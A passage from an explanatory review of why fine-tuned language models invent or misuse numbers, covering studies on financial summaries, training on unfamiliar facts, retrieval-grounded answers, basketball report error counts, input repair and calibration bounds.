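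The researchers then had each model summarize 240 texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from the annual reports that US companies file with regulators. Half of the texts stated absolute amounts. The rest did not, though some of these gave percentages. A program searched each summary for currency amounts that the input did not support. The table shows the share of summaries in which it found at least one such amount.

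| Input | Texts | Before fine-tuning | After financial writing | After writing, questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Annual reports, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| Annual reports, with amounts | 40 | 35.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| All | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

Most of the 5.4% flagged before fine-tuning were false alarms. Nearly all of those summaries were of annual reports that stated amounts, and Li and Liu checked them and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly. Two people also checked the outputs for 50 of the inputs. The program missed only one of the 88 summaries that both marked as containing an invented currency amount. It raised seven false alarms, six of them on the original model, so the high rates for the fine-tuned models should be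 about right. The program also looked for amounts without a currency and for vaguer claims, such as stable debt levels, but it missed nearly half of those.

The texts without amounts give the clearest result, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. One excerpt, about the chip company Nvidia, included only a 142% rise in revenue from data centers. The original model repeated this figure. The version trained on financial writing produced revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million. It also added a fall in operating income, although neither operating income nor cash flow appeared in the excerpt.

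The same figures kept appearing for unrelated companies. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of this version's summaries, and the words "operating cash flow of USD" in 97%. In the version with arithmetic training, "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries. None of these phrases appeared in the original model's output. Li and Liu set the models to always choose the most likely next word. According to the likelihood argument, a system used this way should keep writing the same figure when the input doesn't determine one.

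The training did improve other tasks. On an automatically scored five-point scale, lists of key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9, while summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Each task had only ten test texts, but the results suggest that the model learned what financial documents usually look like and followed that form even when the input lacked the content for it.

### Did the amounts come from the training texts?

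Li and Liu describe the repeated figures as memorized. This is plausible, because the figures appeared only after fine-tuning and differed between the two versions. But they don't report whether "USD 3.3 billion" occurs in the training targets, or how often. They leave it to future work to identify which training examples or statistics produce the figures.

The training could have had this effect in at least two ways. The target summaries may have stated amounts that their inputs lacked, as the basketball reports did with winning streaks. Or every amount in the targets may have been grounded, but nearly all the training inputs contained amounts. The model would then have learned that a summary always gives revenue and cash flow, with no example of what to write when the input gives neither.

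The two cases need different fixes. In the second, there would be no ungrounded facts to remove, so cleaning the targets would change nothing. The training set would instead need inputs without amounts, paired with summaries that give none. A further version, trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, provides weak evidence for this explanation. When it summarized synthetic texts, it mostly repeated amounts that were in the input, probably because it had learned from targets that did the same.

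Li and Liu did not train a model on cleaned targets, which could have helped to tell the two explanations apart. Their experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can cause a model to invent numbers, but it doesn't test whether cleaning prevents this. The study of Llama 2 on patient summaries did include a cleaned version of the training data, but it found too few invented numbers to settle the question.

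### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

After training on arithmetic, the overall rate of invented numbers in Li and Liu's tests rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. The whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts, where the rate rose from 58.8% to 95.0%. On the annual reports, the number of summaries with an invented amount fell from 72 to 62 out of 80. These results do not support Li and Liu's general conclusion that training on arithmetic increased the invention of numbers.

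The version with arithmetic was also trained on 3.5 times as many examples. To separate the effects of quantity and content, Li and Liu trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing with no arithmetic. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, so more training of the same kind did not raise the rate.

Li and Liu acknowledge a serious flaw in this control. On all 27 synthetic texts they inspected, the control model repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit, which left little room for invented figures. They say this affects the comparison with the 82.5% but not the 26-point gap between the control and the version with arithmetic. That gap is measured from the same 64.6%, though, so it is probably too large as well.

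The paper also argues that a lack of arithmetic ability did not cause the errors. A version trained only on calculation exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems. The original model never did, but 16 is still a poor score. A better argument is that summarizing a text without amounts requires no calculation, and the original model did this almost without error.

Several figures in the paper are inconsistent. The abstract gives 98% for the version with arithmetic, but the tables give 90.8%. The rate before fine-tuning is 5.4% in one table and 5.8% in another, while the detailed counts give 15 of 240, or 6.3%. These discrepancies are small compared with the rise after fine-tuning, but they matter when comparing the fine-tuned versions. The study used only one small model and synthetic training data, so larger models or human-written training texts could give different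 rates.

### Two meanings of "unsupported"

Many studies of fine-tuned language models check whether the model had already learned a fact in its earlier training, while the basketball and medical experiments check whether the fact is in the input.

Michael Dahlquist's infobox doesn't mention the band Silkworm, but a large language model may have learned during pretraining that he played in it. Someone who cleans the data by comparing it with the input would delete the band, while someone who checks what the model knows would keep it if the model knows the fact.

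The model may not have learned Dwight Howard's 26 points before fine-tuning, but it can copy them from the table, so both standards would keep them. Both would remove a fact that is neither in the input nor already learned. They differ only on facts that the model has already learned but the input lacks. Keeping those facts does not force the model to guess during training, but it still teaches the model to add material from outside the input.

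### Training on facts that the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what a model knew by asking it each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts. As it learned the unknown ones, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. The training answers were true, so false data can't explain the errors.

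Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on ordinary instruction data, in which people had written long answers to all sorts of requests. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works on one training answer at a time:

1. A language model splits the answer into single claims and picks out those that require factual knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims, and the model that will later be fine-tuned answers each question twice.
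3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that agrees with it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The language model rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

For the main test, the researchers varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims they kept. Every version of the training data used the same prompts and contained 302 refusals and 1,777 other answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on each version and asked it for biographies of 500 people. A separate program checked the claims in these biographies against Wikipedia.

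| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in total | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The share of supported claims in the biographies was about 12 points higher when every factual claim in the training answers was known. A second test, on people, places and other subjects from many fields, showed a similar pattern, with 84.7% of claims supported when the training answers were fully known and about 79% for the other two versions.

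The model trained on known facts also gave fewer supported claims in total, but only because it refused so often. The biographies it did write contained about 9.4 supported claims on average, compared with 8.8 and 7.4 for the other two versions. They also contained fewer unsupported claims, about 8.7 on average, compared with 13.4 and 11.6. Some of this improvement may come from the model refusing to write about little-known people, which would leave it with easier subjects.

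Surprisingly, the versions with 50% and 0% known claims did equally badly. The refusals in the training data may explain this, though Becker and colleagues did not test that explanation. In the version with only known claims, the training data gave answers where the facts were known to the model and refusals where too few were. In the other versions, many answers also contained unknown facts, so refusals no longer marked the limits of the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues found something similar with trivia questions, where "I don't know" helped only when the researchers attached it to unfamiliar questions.

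Their comparison with an older method, which deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, suggests that refusals explain only part of the improvement. The older method raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, while refusals stayed at three or four out of 500. The number of supported claims hardly changed, so the model produced roughly a third fewer unsupported ones.

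The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those were creative writing tasks that it could have done. The main test covers only one base model and one dataset. The training answers with fully known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 13.8 and 12.6. Biographies contain many dates, but the researchers did not count errors in numbers separately.

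### True text can help less than text the model believes

If unfamiliar facts are harmful, a model might do better when fine-tuned on its own writing than on an encyclopedia. Newman and colleagues tested this with biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025). They trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on either Wikipedia text or text the model itself had written about the same subjects.

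They also compared ways of filtering the text. One filter kept only the claims that Wikipedia supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations as it processes the claim. The researchers treat the probe's prediction as a sign of what the model believes. They cut all the training texts to the same number of claims, because shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B on biographies of people who were not in the training data.

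| Training text | Claims kept | Share of claims supported | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | All, up to the length limit | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Those the probe accepted | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| The model's own | A random selection | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
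| The model's own | Those the probe accepted | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The best result came from the model's own text filtered with the probe, even though it contained more false claims than the text filtered against Wikipedia. The Wikipedia text, which the researchers assumed was entirely correct, did no better than a random selection of the model's own claims. When the researchers removed the claims that the probe rejected, the Wikipedia text's result rose by 12 points, even though those claims were presumably true. Filtering the model's own text with the probe also gave the highest average in all three subject areas for all three models, although for Llama 2 on plots it led the Wikipedia filter by only 0.1 points.

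The share of supported claims rose, but the texts became much shorter. Mistral's biographies contained roughly 19 supported claims each before the extra training and about eight with the best method. Most of the drop in unsupported claims therefore came from the biographies being shorter. Length can't explain the differences between the trained versions, though, because their biographies were similarly long.

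There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison with Wikipedia. The researchers had ten generated texts for each subject but only one from Wikipedia, so they trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. This may have given the models more opportunity to memorize unfamiliar facts, which seems to cause the harm. The probe also isn't a pure measure of belief, because the researchers trained it on claims about a separate set of people, checked against Wikipedia. Newman and colleagues did not report results for numbers separately either.

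As with the basketball journalists' mostly true sentences, truth alone did not make a good training text.

### Guessing or forgetting?

The usual explanation for these results is that a model learns to guess blindly, as Kang and colleagues found with Llama 2. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead that new facts damage the old ones stored in the same network.

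The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while it was mainly learning the format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model memorized the new facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

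To find out why, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), resembled those of real cities. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than four points.

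The researchers then replaced one or two parts of each city-like name with random characters. In the table below, "similarity" is how close the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

| Names of the 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real cities |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
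| City-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. The network represents each place as a vector, k, and training on a new fact changes the answers for other places too. For an old place, the change in the score of a possible answer is

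change = η · a · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and a depends on how the training step affects that answer. The last factor is the overlap between the two places' vectors. After training on "Bergadena is in Greece", the score for Greece also rises when the question is about Milan, because the two vectors overlap. If this happens often enough, Greece overtakes Italy and the model gets Milan wrong. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan, so it does little damage.

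They also tested a remedy called self-distillation. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and continued with the full mixture. The loss then had an additional term:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · KL(copy ‖ model)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes the model for moving away from the copy's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, accuracy on old facts fell only about two points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, also preserved accuracy on old facts. However, the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

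The damage was smaller with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above the starting value.

The experiments are good evidence that new facts can interfere with old ones, but they do not rule out that the model learned to guess. Kaplan and colleagues argue that if it had, random identifiers should have done as much harm as city-like names. But a model can learn to limit its guessing to questions that resemble those it had to guess on in training. In the translation experiment by Raunak and colleagues, mismatched pairs also did little harm to sentences of a different kind. Guessing could therefore produce much the same pattern as interference.

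The two explanations also cover different errors. Forgetting can explain why a model gets Milan wrong after previously getting it right, but not why it makes up details about a person it never knew anything about. The latter is probably what happened in many of the biographies that Becker and colleagues tested.

The input did not contain the answer in either experiment. A model that summarizes a basketball table can take Howard's 26 points from the table, so forgetting is unlikely to explain an error in that figure. The study used facts such as which country a place is in, and the researchers did not measure invented numbers.

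### Answers that ignore their documents

In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied ClimateGPT, a model based on Llama 2 that is meant to rely on its input when answering questions about climate change. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Those passages supported only 30% of the claims in its answers. When the model answered without them, 25% of its claims still matched them, so it seems to have made little use of the passages it received.

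The researchers found a likely cause in the training data. In the largest set of training examples with passages, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the human answers. The writers had listed the web pages they used, and a program later selected passages from those pages. As with the Wikipedia infoboxes, this automatic pairing matched texts with inputs that did not fully support them. In a smaller set written by experts, the passages supported just 52% of the claims, because the experts had supplied passages only for their most important claims.

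Thulke and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with different parts of the data left out. In the table, closed-ended tasks include a text in the prompt, for example one to summarize, while open-ended questions don't.

| Examples left out | Claims supported by the passages |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Those with added passages | 57% |
| Those with added passages, and closed-ended tasks | 49% |
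| Those with added passages, and open-ended questions | 58% |
| All three | 53% |

Leaving out the examples with added passages nearly doubled the share of supported claims. The answers hardly got shorter, so the average number of supported claims per answer rose from about 6 to 11. On a second set of questions, about climate policy, the share rose from 44% to 58%. The closed-ended tasks seem to have helped, probably because about 90% of the claims in their answers were supported by the provided text.

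This is the closest of these studies to the basketball experiment, because the researchers cleaned the data by comparing targets with inputs. But they removed whole sets of examples instead of single unsupported claims, and those sets also contained irrelevant passages, which could teach a model to ignore its passages. The developers had added them to prepare the model for poor search results, and in about 1,000 closed-ended examples, all of the added passages were irrelevant. Removing these examples may explain part of the improvement, and no training run separated that effect from the effect of removing unsupported claims.

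The measurements are also rough. The researchers used GPT-4o to split the answers into claims and check whether the passages supported them. When this method was tested on other models' answers, it caught only 29.5% of those that people had labeled unfaithful, though the researchers suspect that some of the labels were wrong. A separate program that checks for unsupported words also showed an improvement, with the share of fully supported answers rising from 6% to 34%.

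Newer models did better on the same questions without this cleaning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 67%, and GPT-4o reached 72%. Their prompt told them to use only the passages, and their general training was different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much unsupported text their training data contained.

The study did not count unsupported numbers, but one of its examples contains one. When asked about the Global Stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, the original ClimateGPT wrote that the review was scheduled to begin in 2023, a year the passages did not support. The researchers point out that such a detail may still be useful to a reader, which is also true of much that the basketball journalists added.

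*Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025) reports that models for this kind of task also improve when trained on their own answers instead of human ones. It attributes this to the model's knowledge and recommends against teaching new facts at this stage. But the model's own answers may also stay closer to the retrieved documents than human answers do, so the result could fit either meaning of "unsupported".

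Thulke and colleagues suggest a way to keep the examples they removed. A program could search for passages that support each claim in a human answer and use those passages as the input, much as Thomson and colleagues added missing facts to the basketball tables. If the search finds nothing, a language model could write a supporting passage. They have not yet tested either idea.

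## Which wrong numbers remain when the data are clean?

Systems trained on cleaned reports seldom add facts from outside the table, but they still misuse the figures in it. They credit one player's points to another, or write that a team outscored its opponent when it scored fewer points. Badly arranged input tables and faulty arithmetic cause other wrong numbers, and large language models still made both kinds of error in 2025.

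### Right figures in wrong sentences

Wang read 30 reports by NCP, the system that plans its content before writing, after it had trained on the full cleaned basketball corpus. It made wrong claims in 11.84% of its sentences and ungrounded ones in 3.07%. A second version of NCP, which had an extra training task called table reconstruction, made wrong claims in 8.94% and ungrounded ones in 3.25%. That is 27 and 22 wrong claims, or a little under one per report. (The paper lists 246 sentences for NCP and 228 for the other version, but the percentages give whole numbers of sentences only if one swaps these totals.)

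A wrong claim names the wrong player or team, or misjudges a figure. Wang prints several examples of system errors:

| What the system wrote | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Jahlil Okafor led the Sixers with 22 points, 6 rebounds and 4 blocks | The figures belong to his teammate Joel Embiid |
| The Rockets started quickly, outscoring the Nuggets 21–31 in the first quarter | By these figures, the Nuggets outscored the Rockets |
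| The Heat forced 20 turnovers from the Sixers | The Heat committed the 20 turnovers |
| LeBron James was Cleveland's "lone bright spot" with 20 points. Kevin Love, with 17, was the only starter in double figures | The two sentences contradict each other |
| Dirk Nowitzki led the Mavericks in scoring with 22 points. JJ Barea finished with 32 | Barea led the Mavericks |

Okafor's figures would lower RG precision, the share of extracted facts that match the table. Nowitzki's and Barea's totals probably would not, since each matches the right player's record. The error there is in the word "led", and the extractor checks only the figures.

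Removing ungrounded sentences could do little about this kind of error. To use "led" correctly, a system has to compare the scores of all the players on a team, which it doesn't learn by copying single figures. Wang cites earlier work that calculated such comparisons in advance and added the results to the input.

Cleaning also leaves some ungrounded details in the data. The tables don't give the day of the game, but the day usually appears in the same sentence as the score, and the cleaning program keeps that sentence. In two sample reports on the same Cleveland game, the one from NCP gave the day as Friday and the one from the version with the extra task gave it as Monday, so at least one was wrong.

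### Putting each number back in its cell

When a system copies, it takes a number from a cell and puts it in a sentence. Table reconstruction trains it to do the reverse:

1. NCP's planner chooses the records for the report. The extra component receives these records without their values, so it has only the name of the player or team, the type of statistic, and whether the team is at home.
2. Whenever the reference text contains a number, the component compares the decoder's internal state with each of these empty cells. It then assigns each cell a probability of being the number's source.
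3. The training program adds a penalty for giving the correct cell a low probability:

   extra loss = − Σ log p(correct cell | decoder state at the number)

When a sentence gives Dwight Howard's points as 26, the component has to choose Howard's points over his rebounds and over James Harden's points, and it can't simply look for a cell that contains 26. It can succeed only if the decoder's state records whom the sentence is about and which statistic comes next. A system needs the same information to copy the right figure.

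The task raised NCP's RG precision from 94.21 to 95.70 and the average number of extracted facts from 36.0 to 37.5. In the Cleveland game, the new version correctly credited Embiid with the 22 points. But the gain in precision and the drop in wrong claims from 27 to 22 are both small enough to be due to chance. The same hand count also showed fewer repeated sentences, and the evidence for that drop is stronger.

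### How people count the errors

Wang's hand count uses four broad categories and gives no measure of agreement between readers. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a more careful procedure in which three people independently read each report, mark and correct every error, and assign it to a category. The researchers then combine the three versions by majority vote.

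| Category | Example from a made-up report on a Grizzlies–Suns game | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies had 2 losses | 0 |
| Name, including places and days | The teams played on Monday | Wednesday |
| Word | Marc Gasol was "leading" the Grizzlies with 18 points | Mike Conley led them with 24 |
| Context | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, just after a sentence on Gasol | Thomas played for the Suns |
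| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season | Sources give no average for that date |
| Other | Anything else | |

Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, and a report credits Williams with Hill's figures. A reader could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. The rule is to mark the fewest errors, so the reader marks the name.

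The readers judge each statement against what really happened, not against the system's input. If a system invents the Suns' next opponent and happens to be right, the readers count no error, although the statement is still a hallucination. Thomson and Reiter think this standard is closer to what users want. It is also easier for people who follow basketball to apply, because they can use their usual sources.

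Suitable readers were hard to find. Eighteen crowd workers took a qualifying test that required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort, four failed, and three of the four who passed accepted the job. Each report cost about $30 in payments and fees and required half an hour of a researcher's time.

The three readers checked 21 reports, seven from each of three neural systems. They found 418 errors, or about 20 per report:

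| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Number | 184 |
| Name | 105 |
| Word | 80 |
| Context | 19 |
| Not checkable | 6 |
| Other | 3 |
| No majority on the category | 21 |

Agreement between readers on the categories was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because one reader had marked nothing, usually by oversight, so using three readers helps. These systems were not trained on Wang's cleaned reports, so the counts do not measure how many errors remain after cleaning.

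Automatic extraction missed most of the number and name errors in the same 21 reports. Thomson and Reiter ran an extended extractor, which also recognized days and upcoming opponents, and it found only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors. Only 57% of the number errors it reported were real.

One reason is that the extractor needs the text to state a fact in the same form as the data. It can check "scored 30 points" but not "posted a double-double", which means reaching ten or more in two statistics. It missed a false claim that the Raptors outscored the Heat 64–52 in the first half, because the tables gave points only by quarter. Wang's enlarged tables do include a first-half total. The extractor also had no data on earlier games, so it couldn't check a claim that a player had scored 37 points over two games (the true figure was 33).

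After training on the original reports, NCP had an RG precision that implied about four wrong facts per report, but the readers found 10.9 number errors and 5.3 name errors per report in its text. The two counts came from different games, and some of the name errors involved days and places, which the ordinary extractor ignores, but the gap is too large to dismiss. An RG precision of 95 therefore doesn't mean that only 5% of a system's figures are wrong.

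### Repairing the input

A system can also write a wrong number because its input table is incomplete or confusing. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024) tested this in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, using election tables from ToTTo, where the input is a few highlighted cells.

In one case, the highlighted cells named both candidates in a 1996 election but gave only the loser's share of the vote, 7.54%. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 attributed that share to the winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, and invented a share of 22.38% for her opponent. When the researchers added Norton's 90% and her party to the input, the model gave both results correctly.

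The researchers first fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and checked 754 outputs from each. The smaller model made errors in 124 outputs and the larger in 86. They then repaired the inputs behind these 210 outputs by hand. They added missing cells, replaced symbols such as "±" with descriptive headings, and split cells that combined a candidate, a party and a percentage. They ran the T5 models again without retraining them, and also tested two sizes of Llama 2 on 40 of the hardest inputs.

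| Model | Inputs | All errors before | All errors after | Number errors before | Number errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 12 | 1 |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

Total errors fell by 52 to 76%, and number errors fell from 30 to 3 across the four models. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers chose inputs that had already led to errors. Almost any change to such an input is more likely to remove an error than to add one, and the researchers did not test irrelevant changes for comparison. The Norton example is still convincing, because no model could have found her vote share in the original input.

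Repairs did little to reduce unsupported additions. The two Llama models made 12 before the repairs and 10 after, even though their prompt limited them to the table. On the 40 hardest inputs, outputs with omissions rose from 9 to 26 across the four models. Part of this increase may come from the counting method, which classed an output with both an error and an omission only as an error. Once a repair removed the error, the output counted as an omission.

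The arrangement of the data matters even when nothing is missing. In *Input Matters*, the later study of basketball summaries written by two large language models, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the models data on the same games in three formats. The figures are errors per 100 words.

| Format of the game log | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions of each play | 7.05 | 6.04 |
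| Table with one row per play | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON, with a labeled field for each detail | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the error rate by about two thirds but made the input five to six times as long. By a similar counting method, the three systems Thomson and Reiter tested made about 6.9 errors per 100 words, but those systems worked from tables of totals, not logs of every play.

Many of the remaining number errors were faulty calculations. Llama wrote that two Lakers players had combined for 63 points when the total was 77, and it often added up players' points despite an instruction not to. It also gave 8 to 12 figures for each quarter, compared with 5 or 6 for Qwen, so it had more chances to make a mistake.

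### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that some models must produce false statements when generating text without a prompt, even if their training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

The results concern arbitrary facts, which follow no rule. For example, knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help to work out anyone else's. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. By a standard statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthday isn't in the training text.

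A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model has to produce birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as the source does. It has no information about the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements are false.

For birthdays, the bound of Kalai and colleagues is

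error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model gets at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99% and relies on several assumptions:

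- The training text contains no false statements.
- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others.
- People ask about the same subjects as often as the training text covers them.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The model is close to calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. The minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models, because an uncalibrated model can say "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question. Ordinary training on text favors calibration, but later training can change this. GPT-4, for example, was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. Developers have little incentive to train models to admit ignorance, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined give no credit for it.

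A system that has the table doesn't have to remember Dwight Howard's 26 points, so none of this applies to them. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a source it has been given, since a program could check each text against the source and discard those that contradict it. They say the same of arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

The bound doesn't make invented winning streaks inevitable either. It depends on how many facts of a given kind the training text contains, and cleaning can remove statements about recent form. But a large language model has already been trained on many sports reports before fine-tuning.

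Errors that contradict a supplied source therefore need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues discuss one possibility, that the model is badly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the word was in the question and has only one. Language models process chunks of text instead of single letters, which makes counting letters hard. The related DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before it answers, counts letters reliably.

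### How often do language models misread a table?

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models find figures in company reports. They hid a number in a sentence from a US company's annual report and asked the model to restore it from the report's tables and the neighboring sentences. The models had no training for the task but reasoned step by step before answering. The table below covers 300 hidden figures that financial experts had confirmed could be worked out from the material provided.

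| Model | All 300 | Read from one cell (212) | One measure compared across periods or categories (58) | Two measures (22) | Three or more measures or several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0% | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

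The three strongest models got 3 to 6% of the figures wrong even when the answer was in a single cell. Calculations were generally harder, although the last column covers only eight figures.

On a larger set of 2,406 figures from 453 companies, Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. This set may be too easy, because the researchers kept a figure only if these three models agreed that it could be worked out. Many errors involved scale or units. Llama, for instance, would write "$150" for $150 million. Correcting such mistakes would have raised its accuracy on this set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

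Some wrong answers came from plausible calculations. In one report, a fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a $62.1 million shopping center. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of that price and answered $55.9 million. They ignored the venture's debt, which they could have worked out from a table. Gemini subtracted the debt first and got the correct answer, $20.2 million.

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The test also forces a model to supply a particular figure, whereas a model writing its own report can leave out uncertain figures.

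Errors add up in longer texts. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which open models with about 7 billion parameters described weather data, ice hockey games, phones and other subjects without special training. Between 76% and 86% of the models' texts contained at least one error of fact or meaning.

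Song and colleagues also fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3-32B, on different datasets and tested it on the same subjects. One dataset has automatically built references, which they consider likely to be noisy. Training on it led to more errors and lower coverage on most subjects than training on WebNLG, whose human-written references match their inputs closely. The datasets differ in other ways, so noise may not be the only reason.

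Newer models seldom add true facts from outside the data when their instructions forbid it. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) describes a test in which models explored datasets and reported their findings. Annotators checked 1,850 of them for true statements that the model could not have derived from the data. Most models made no such statements, and the rate was below 5% for the others. When models did add facts to findings about company accounts, they typically cited a real event, such as an acquisition, to explain a change in the figures. The annotators did not check for wrong numbers.
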